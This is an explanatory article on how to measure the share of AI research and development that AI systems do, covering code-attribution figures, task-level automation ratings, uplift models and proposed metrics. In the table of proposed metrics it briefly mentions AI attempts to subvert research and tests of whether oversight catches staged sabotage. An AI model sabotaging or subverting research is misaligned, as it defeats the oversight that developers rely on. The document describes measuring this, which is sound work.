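# Measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI systems

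## What AI research consists of and what a share of it means

AI research and development (AI research for short) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including making them safe. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI companies now give a growing part to their own AI systems, which write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. The automation share is the proportion of a specified body of this work that AI systems do. Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed various ways to measure it.

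The share of AI R&D done by AI systems is of interest because of what it might foreshadow. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that automation could bring forward both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and could strengthen or weaken human oversight of the process. They also find large gaps in the data. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

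According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that it merged into its codebase in May. Three months later, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic put the part of its AI research that Claude leads at 26%. These figures can both be right because the first is a share of lines of code and the second is a share of rated research work. A share means very little without its denominator, the body of work it is measured against.

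### The stages of the work

David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each about what their work consists of. Four had experience developing large language models at leading industrial labs or on leading open-source projects. His resulting report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes this work as a loop of four stages.

Researchers begin by creating hypotheses. Owen separates high-level planning, such as choosing a research direction, from the detailed planning that turns an idea into particular experiments. Next they design the experiments, which involves most of the engineering. They write a first working version, make existing code faster or able to run at large scale, and debug. To run the experiments, they allocate computing power, submit jobs to computing clusters and monitor long training runs for faults. Then they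 analyse the results to see whether they support the hypothesis and why the system behaved as it did. Smaller versions of this cycle occur within the larger one. For example, when a prototype crashes, the researcher forms a hypothesis about the crash and tests it.

The time a research task takes does not match its importance. Six of the eight participants stressed how much planning matters, but their descriptions suggest that it takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take much more. One participant had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, a way to reduce the computation a model needs to relate the parts of a text to each other. Another expected a single fairly complex method to need five rounds of debugging. A measure that weights work by hours will therefore give planning little weight, even though a badly chosen topic can waste all the work that follows.

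Eight interviews from 2024 are better evidence about the structure of the work than about the speed of automation. All eight people expected engineering to be automated first. Six expected that over the following five years AI would mostly assist people and would not fully automate any significant task. Two expected agents that would implement experiments from a plain-language description. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, and that engineers need only supply the goal. If that report is accurate, the two who expected such agents were closest on timing, at least at Anthropic. The predicted order has held up, since Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

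Chan and colleagues roughly follow Owen's stages and note where AI might be used in each. AI has already been used in some of this work, including planning. In one experiment they cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. They also expect the tasks themselves to change, with people doing more to check whether AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly.

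Neither account treats deciding which models to keep and release as a separate stage. A lab produces many model variants, which are candidate versions such as the checkpoints saved during a training run or the products of competing training recipes. A selection decision is the choice to continue, keep, deploy, withdraw or discard one of them. Existing schemes cover parts of this. Owen lists prioritisation and the allocation of compute. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty research tasks modelled on the standard database of American jobs, treats whether to scale up a training recipe as a matter of taste. Chan and colleagues count deployment among the "high-stakes decisions" they would survey. Selection deserves separate treatment because it can take very few hours and still determine which systems exist afterwards.

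### Share, acceleration, selection and uplift

How much of the work AI does, how much faster models improve and who makes the selection decisions can change independently, but public discussion tends to conflate them.

The automation share doesn't determine acceleration, the factor by which models improve faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated most of its tasks but still waits on a single human activity, such as setting the research direction. Its automation share is high, but its models may improve no faster than before. Substantial acceleration can also come before full automation. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, objected to the treatment of AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly because the argument missed this possibility. Acceleration can also have causes unrelated to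 automation. For example, a lab that buys more chips may speed up with no help from AI.

Neither quantity measures who chooses which models to keep. AI could do 99% of a lab's work by hours while people choose every model the lab keeps. At another lab, people might write all the code by hand but let an AI system rank the checkpoints and discard all but the best.

Uplift is the factor by which a person's or a team's output rises when they use AI. Measuring it requires a comparison with the same people doing the same kind of work without AI, which can be observed directly only in an experiment, whereas acceleration is measured against the past. An assistant that only answers questions can give a researcher uplift while barely changing the automation share, because it completes no tasks itself. The share can also be high without any uplift, for example if AI writes all of a team's code but fixing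 its mistakes uses up the time saved. Uplift doesn't necessarily make the models improve faster, since a team with twice the output may lack the computing power to test its ideas.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 illustrate the spread. In addition to the 80% share of merged code, Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. The eightfold figure compares quantities of code, and the company says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the company expects that it is also somewhat high. None of the three figures measures how much faster Claude improved.

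The distinction matters in practice because companies' safety rules refer to different quantities. As quoted by Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which is an acceleration. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is the same impact as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is much nearer to uplift. A company could meet one threshold and be well short of the other.

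### A lab with 100 hours a week

Suppose the staff of a small lab work a total of 100 hours a week. Of these, 50 go to coding, 20 to running experiments, 20 to analysis and 10 to deciding what to try and which model variants to keep. AI then takes over 90% of the coding and half of the work of running experiments.

| Work | Hours before | Hours AI takes over | Hours left to people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
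| Coding | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Analysis | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deciding | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

The automation share is 90% measured by code, 55% measured by the hours the work used to take, and 0% measured by decisions. Rating the four kinds of work separately and taking an unweighted average would give 35%. Each figure is correct for its denominator, so a company could publish only the 90% without lying.

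The same numbers put a limit on uplift. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, caps the speed-up of a whole process by the parts that nobody has sped up. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the old hours and does that part *k* times faster, output can rise by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

With *p* at 0.55 and AI ten times faster, the factor is just under 2. If AI's part took no time, *p*/*k* would be zero and the factor would be 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2. People would still need 45 hours to produce what used to take a week of 100 hours, so 100 hours would yield at most 2.2 times the old weekly output. Automating only the coding, so that each human hour of coding produces ten times as much, would multiply the whole lab's output by at most 1.8.

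Time spent checking AI's work lowers the limit. If staff spend 15 hours reviewing the work AI did in place of their 55 hours, what used to be a week's work still takes 60 human hours, and the limit falls to about 1.7. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once the company began to push more code through the organisation, and cites Amdahl's law to explain why.

Near full automation, the law implies that a small rise in AI's share can greatly raise the ceiling on speedup. Suppose AI takes over everything except the 10 hours of deciding. Its share by old hours is then 90%, and the ceiling is 10 times. If AI takes over nine of those ten hours too, its share rises only to 99%, but the ceiling rises to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck could therefore speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. This is also the stage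 at which people would hand over the selection decisions.

The ceiling of 2.2 depends on two assumptions. The first is that human labour is the only scarce input. Three participants in Owen's interviews raised compute as a possible obstacle to automation, and a lab that wants to run 2.2 times as many experiments of the same size needs 2.2 times the computing power. This makes the real gain smaller. The second assumption is that each unit of output always requires the same amount of human direction. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that most progress is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that each person now directs far more work than before. If ten hours of deciding could guide twice as much work, the lab would need 40 human hours to produce an old week's output, and the ceiling would rise to 2.5. Whether the same hours of deciding can guide more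 work is an open empirical question that cannot be settled by measuring the share of code AI writes.

### When the denominator moves

The example so far assumes that the lab does only the work it did in the old week, but no real lab keeps its work fixed like this. The staff now have 55 free hours, and how they use those hours changes the share.

If they do more of everything in the old proportions, the automation share measured by old hours stays at 55%, even though output rises to its limit of 2.2 times the old level. The hours spent on deciding rise from 10 to 22.

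Now suppose that they spend the freed time on new kinds of work, such as reading the logs of AI agents, checking AI-written code, and building tools that nobody had time for. People again work 100 hours, and AI does work that would once have taken them 55. AI now performs 35% of the total, 55 out of 155 hours' worth of work. Its share has dropped by 20 percentage points, although it does the same work as before. If AI then takes on another 45 hours' worth of tasks that no one would have attempted by hand, it performs 100 out of 200, and its share rises to 50%.

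Some of the work done with AI would not have been done without it. In Anthropic's internal *Claude at Work Survey*, staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and said that 27% of that Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Taken at face value, this means about 16% of all the work was new. Excluding the new work from both the Claude-assisted work and the total lowers the 60% to roughly 52%. This correction is crude because the survey offered answers in bands 20 points wide. The survey also asked what percentage of work "involves" Claude, which is a looser standard than Claude doing the work.

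Some work would not be done at all without AI, and there is no obvious way to decide how many hours it should count for. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 8,000 hours, as much as 80 weeks of work at the lab in the example. But no one would have spent four years on it, so counting all those hours inflates AI's share, while leaving them out ignores useful work.

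A fixed list of tasks avoids some of this but becomes outdated. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do some tasks on a human list, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, if they can communicate in other ways, and that future AI progress may take routes that do not resemble present-day research at all. Staff surveys have a related problem. Chan and colleagues note that people may stop reporting the gain from an automated task once they no longer think of it as part of their job. Statisticians who compile price indices face the same trade-off, since updating the shopping basket to reflect current purchases makes it no longer comparable with last year's. It is probably best to publish AI's share of the old work alongside its share of the present work, with each clearly labeled.

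### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

Owen proposed in August 2024 that researchers measure how people in AI labs spend their time, for example by screen recording. Five of his eight participants preferred studies of productivity with AI tools to tests of autonomous agents. In early 2026, CSET called for new indicators and more systematic collection of existing ones. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March. In June, Anthropic published the internal data cited above, and Epoch AI released its catalogue of tasks, with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each one.

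Anthropic then applied Epoch AI's scale, now labelled Automation Levels AL0 to AL5, to its own work. In September 2026 this produced the 26% figure, which Raj reports was up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes the figure as one of three measurements; the others concern the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. In two years the field went from interviews to a published index. The index still relies on Anthropic's own account of its work, although the company says it plans to bring in independent evaluators.

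Chan and colleagues' framework is the broadest of these proposals because it covers the consequences of automation as well as its extent. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They define oversight as people understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved, since a company may have capable reviewers and good monitoring tools but not use them, to save time or money.

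Automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, can be monitored more continuously than human employees would accept, and may come to make fewer errors than people. They could also free researchers' time for checking. But they produce more code and more decisions per day for someone to review, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the familiarity they need to spot mistakes in it. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and if progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes. An automation share does not show whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In the lab with 100 hours, for example, staff might put all 55 freed hours into review, or put them all into more experiments and review nothing. Measured by the hours the original work took before automation, AI's share of that work is 55% in both cases.

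The 14 metrics fall into four families by method of data collection. The right-hand column lists what each metric bears on. "Extent" stands for the extent of automation, "progress" for AI progress, and "need" for the amount of oversight the work requires.

| Family | Metric | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI scores on AI research tasks | Extent, progress |
| Experimental | 2. Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Extent, progress, need |
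| Experimental | 3. Tests of whether oversight catches staged sabotage | Oversight capacity |
| Experimental | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Need |
| Experimental | 5. Yearly fall in compute for a given performance | Extent, progress |
| Survey-based | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Extent, progress, oversight capacity |
| Survey-based | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight achieved, need |
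| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Extent, oversight achieved |
| Operational | 9. Defects in AI output, by level of review | Oversight achieved, need |
| Operational | 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Need |
| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent, progress, oversight capacity and achieved |
| Organisational | 12. Division of compute among activities | Extent |
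| Organisational | 13. Capital share (compute as a percentage of research spending) | Extent |
| Organisational | 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | Extent, need |

Chan and colleagues intend the metrics to be used together. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would worry them most if defects in AI output were also rising. They concede that many of the metrics lag, so a troubling trend may appear only when little time is left to act on it. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

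Ten of the 14 measures concern the extent of automation, but very few are relevant to the selection decisions. The permission lists would record whether AI systems may deploy a model without approval, though practice can differ from the formal rules. Only the survey of high-stakes decisions would cover how people and AI systems actually reached a particular decision to launch a training run or release a model, including whether staff adopted an AI recommendation without significant change. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, because a company must first define which decisions count, and its sensitivity as high, because the answers would probably reveal the company's strategy.

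## Counting the code that AI writes

Software work leaves detailed records, which makes code the easiest part of AI research to count. A company still needs a rule for deciding which code AI wrote. Companies use different rules, which produce different percentages.

### How a line comes to count as AI-written

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and the code editor can log the choice. For these tools, Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* defines AI's share of the code as the number of characters accepted from AI divided by the number accepted or typed by hand. The formula leaves out copied and pasted text. If a programmer types 400 characters, accepts 400 and pastes 200, AI's share is 50%, but it would be 40% if the total included the pasted text.

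Agents that write whole files need a different method, such as labelling finished pieces of work. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that labels pull requests "created-by-ai" when it attributes them to AI. The researchers could not observe how the company decided which ones to label. The label also covers the whole pull request, so one in which a person rewrote half the lines may count the same as one that nobody edited.

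The agents' own logs are more precise. Two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, record how many lines they write for each user. He et al. used these logs to determine when each developer began using AI, because the labels might miss some AI help or credit it wrongly. Anthropic uses what it calls an attribution pipeline to trace merged lines back to Claude, and says the pipeline has gaps.

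Outsiders can only look for traces of AI use in public code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) did this for 224 organisations with AI projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. By the second quarter of 2026, they could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests. They call this a minimum, and the true share is probably much higher. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in the first quarter of 2024. Among those with traceable AI use, the increase was 202%. These increases are so similar that either many of the other contributors used AI without leaving a trace, or something else explains much of the growth.

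### Suggested, merged and surviving code

Even with perfect records, AI's share of the code depends on when the lines are counted. Suppose that in one month an agent writes 3,000 lines for a team and people write 600. The team discards half of the agent's lines and 100 of the human lines, then merges the rest. Three months later, 900 of the agent's lines and 400 of the human lines are still in use.

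| Point of counting | AI lines | Human lines | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written | 3,000 | 600 | 83% |
| Merged | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |
| Surviving after three months | 900 | 400 | 69% |

The shares fall in this example because the team discards AI code at a higher rate than its own. That may be realistic, since He and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' code was rewritten and deleted more. But if a team mostly replaced old handwritten code, the surviving share would rise. Google and Anthropic have published shares of new or merged code, but neither figure measures how much of that code lasts.

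AI's measured share of code also depends on whether lines or pull requests are counted. After June 2025, the median AI-labelled pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others, so AI's share of lines was probably higher than its share of pull requests.

### What the companies report

Google's series of figures is the longest. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the company put AI's share of new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds a figure of around 30% for 2025. Both accounts describe the 75% as code that AI generates and engineers then review or approve, but neither gives a formula. Google Research's formula suits autocomplete, where a person accepts each suggestion,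 but it does not fit an agent that edits dozens of files by itself. Google may have changed its method between the first and last figures, which could account for part of the rise.

Anthropic's share started lower and rose faster, from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The early figure may be low partly because pasted text is hard to attribute to a model afterwards. Anthropic says that in the chatbot period its staff generated short snippets and copied them into their editors. A count of everything Claude drafted might have started well above the low single digits.

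Some press reports put Anthropic's share at 90% or more, a figure that comes from public estimates by the company's leaders and includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that staff merged into production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because the attribution pipeline misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. If 80 of every 100 merged lines came from Claude, 8 from such software and 12 from people, Claude's share would be 87% with the automatically generated lines excluded.

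Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer supports the same conclusion. If nearly 20% of the code merged now is not attributable to Claude, the unattributed code alone is almost 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. People who direct agents all day are unlikely to type more than they did before, so Claude or other software probably wrote much of the unattributed code.

The narrower figure is the better measurement, but it doesn't cover quite the right code for measuring AI research. The 80% is a share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, which includes products such as the claude.ai website that have little to do with building models. It excludes any script that a researcher writes for one experiment, runs and never merges.

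Fewer figures are available from other laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, but do not say how OpenAI calculates its figure. The table lists the available figures and what each one measures.

| Where | When | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code |
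| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approve |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code by Claude |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |
| Anthropic | Leaders' estimates | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| Company in He and colleagues | April 2026 | About 90% | Pull requests with an AI label |
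| 224 organisations in Bodkin and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | At least 17% | Public pull requests with traces of AI |

### More code and more output

A study by He and colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months, with no limit on their use of AI tools. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That is far below the tenfold rise someone might expect if they knew only that AI wrote 90% of a company's code.

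The 2.09 figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company in those months. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, relative to coworkers whose use of AI did not change at the same time. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The study's main estimate is that AI had multiplied their output by 1.46 by April 2026. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare each user only with people who had not yet started, gave smaller average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

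The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so the extra pull requests did not come simply from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. The researchers caution that their checks don't measure the value of the added code, and they regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

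Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains into later stages of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

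| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related edits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The often-cited 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits, but releases to users rose only 30%. Agents that work alone contribute nothing to the release figure because they cannot release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Use also lagged behind output in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally grew but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

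Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their data fit a model in which extra code is a poor substitute for that work. This is the logic of Amdahl's law, applied at successive stages. But counting releases may understate the gain, since developers could put more features into each release without releasing more often. AI labs also differ from most software producers because their main product is a model, and an experiment can be valuable even if nobody releases its code. The study is good evidence that lines of code exaggerate output, but it does not give a rate for converting lines of code into AI research output.

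### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to derive such a rate from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He concluded that the researcher uplift, expressed as an equivalent speed-up of everything researchers do, is probably more than 2.

His simplest model divides a researcher's work into code, *C*, and everything else, *O*, such as thinking, writing and communication. It assumes that

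research output = *C*^β × *O*^(1−β),

where β is the fraction of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. He also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, so *O* stays the same. Code rises by a factor of 8, and research output therefore rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

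This exceeds the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when half the work is coding. That limit assumes a fixed mix of code and other work, under which researchers could use at most twice as much code. Kwa reasons that people who choose to produce eight times as much must be substituting some of it for other work. For instance, a researcher might have an agent test every setting instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

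The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, so Kwa repeats the calculation with a more general one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace another. At zero they are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. Large values mean that code can replace other work easily, and the simple model above corresponds to a value of 1. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, *U* the researcher uplift and *M* the rise in code, then for any σ other than 1

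*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

With *M* fixed at 8 and β at 0.5, each value of σ implies a particular speed-up in coding and a particular uplift.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
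| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. When code cannot replace other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they produce eight times the code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. When code easily replaces other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The near-perfect balance is partly luck, since it occurs when code rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

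Kwa rules out values of σ below 0.5 because they would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and researchers to spend less than 17% of their time on it. But Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 in their GitHub data. With that value, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of about 2.5 only if AI makes coding roughly 270 times faster and researchers spend 1.5% of their time on it. The two elasticities are different quantities, since the GitHub estimate concerns stages of software production and Kwa's σ concerns code and the rest of research. Still, if AI labs resemble the developers on GitHub, much of the extra code is probably worth less than the model assumes.

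Kwa partly accounts for this by separating low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI speeds up less. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time used to go to low-stakes work. The model still assumes that a new line is as useful as an old line of the same kind, and that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research.

The conclusion fails if those assumptions are wrong enough. In the simplest model, the uplift is below 2 if more than half of the eightfold rise in code is padding, because useful code has then risen less than fourfold. An early-2025 METR trial gives some evidence of padding. In it, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times in equivalent code, for which Kwa's two-type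 model gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because Anthropic's code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times two quarters later, and he has not found the newer models much wordier.

Researchers may also produce working code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Researchers may also write more code just because coding with AI is fun. The result is also sensitive to β, which Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the simple formula gives 8^(1/3) = 2, before any discount for padding.

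Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that low-value code might account for another factor of about 2, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried about who the figure covers. Anthropic's chart counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average can shift when different people start or stop coding.

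The disagreement is mostly about facts that Anthropic could check, such as how much time its researchers used to spend coding and how much of the new code anyone needs. Until it publishes them, an uplift of about 2 is a reasonable estimate from the eightfold figure, though the true value could be considerably higher or lower. AI help outside coding would raise the uplift. Progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa uses another researcher's rough weights for labour and compute to convert his figure of 2.83 into an overall speed-up of 1.77.

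### What a line count can reveal about research

When a company keeps its counting rule fixed, a rising AI share of code shows that AI is doing more of the programming and people are doing less. Anthropic's share has risen too much for gaps in attribution to explain, and the logs and labels in He and colleagues' study show the same change at a company that does not build frontier models. The share becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Kwa judges that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, so the share could not have doubled after that, while merged code per contributor more than tripled in two quarters.

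Even a high AI share of code doesn't show who decided what the code was for. Suppose a researcher picks fifty training recipes to compare, and Claude writes a 400-line script to run them. AI's share of the code is 100%, the same as if Claude had also picked the recipes. Someone then has to choose which of the fifty resulting models to keep, and recording that choice might take one line in a settings file. AI's share is 99.8% if a person makes the choice and types the line, and 100% if Claude does both.

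## Rating how far each piece of research work is automated

A company can list the tasks its researchers do and rate how much of each one AI performs. This captures work other than coding, such as picking a question, watching a training run or deciding what a result means. Anthropic's index rates tasks on a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
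|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of write-ups | The same work in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
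| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task from start to finish, given a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Suppose a training run crashes. At AL1, an engineer asks a model what an error message means. At AL2, the model also suggests a repair to one function. At AL3, the engineer tells it which logs to search and which repairs to write, then combines the results. At AL4, the engineer asks it to get the run going again and approves the result. At AL5, an agent detects the crash and restarts the run without being asked.

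The steps between levels are not equal, so an average of the ratings would mean little. Anthropic instead reports the share of work at or above a given level, and that share depends on where the boundaries between levels fall. A task reaches AL4, where AI leads, when AI completes most of it. If "most" means more than half, a task can move from AL3 to AL4 when AI's part grows from 45% to 55%, while growth from 55% to 95% may not change the rating.

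The top level also seems to have become stricter in use. Epoch AI's definition of level 5 allows "little or no human involvement". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in Anthropic's version, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. A task that ends with someone glancing at the output and approving it might meet the first definition but not the second.

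### A catalogue of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. Their standard American source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks and skills each involves. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 listed tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so a rating of how far the task is automated would hardly be informative.

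Epoch AI therefore compiled a finer list of tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming. It has six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises as deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating. Each category has subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. "Running", for example, divides into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the models that serve users stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and divided matters of research taste especially finely because people disagree about them. It did not organise the list by stage of training because tasks such as writing experiment code would then appear several times.

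Breaking research into tasks is meant to make forecasts depend less on whatever is easiest to measure. Many forecasters extrapolate from computing power or from the length of the benchmark tasks that AI can complete. But a benchmark may not include anything like coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. A list of tasks shows which parts of the job a benchmark covers. Companies could also use the list to sort their records of AI use, or to ask researchers how much AI helps with each task.

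Epoch AI's ratings are weaker evidence than its list. They are the compilers' judgments of how far current systems automate each task, and the compilers call this approach quite subjective. According to the newsletter edition, these views are the compilers' own and not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole. Someone with access to a lab's records would still have to find out what AI does there.

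### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company calls a prototype, is the first large attempt to rate how far each piece of research work is automated. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the most detailed press account of the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It then organised them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are categories at the finest level, about six times the number of tasks on Epoch AI's list. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and what part AI played, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

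The account includes no rule for weighting the ratings and no mention of a human check on them. Without the weights, the headline figure of 26% is hard to interpret. It could mean about 98 of the 378 finest categories, if each category counts equally, or about 3,900 sampled tasks, if each task counts equally. Those tasks could be concentrated in a few busy categories. Each category has about 40 sampled tasks on average, so a single rating for a category could also hide a lot of variation.

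In August 2026, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. That includes the 26% that Claude led, up from under 1% in February. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. Anthropic published the February and August figures together in September, so it presumably rated February's work in retrospect. If so, the February figure depends on how well the records describe how people worked six months earlier.

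No newer reading of the index had appeared by mid-October, and EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure then. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company report on the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". He did not say whether the report would update the index.

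The same day, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's confidential research, staff and performance data. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. This is consistent with the absence of AL5 work, although METR was studying the pace of progress, not checking the index.

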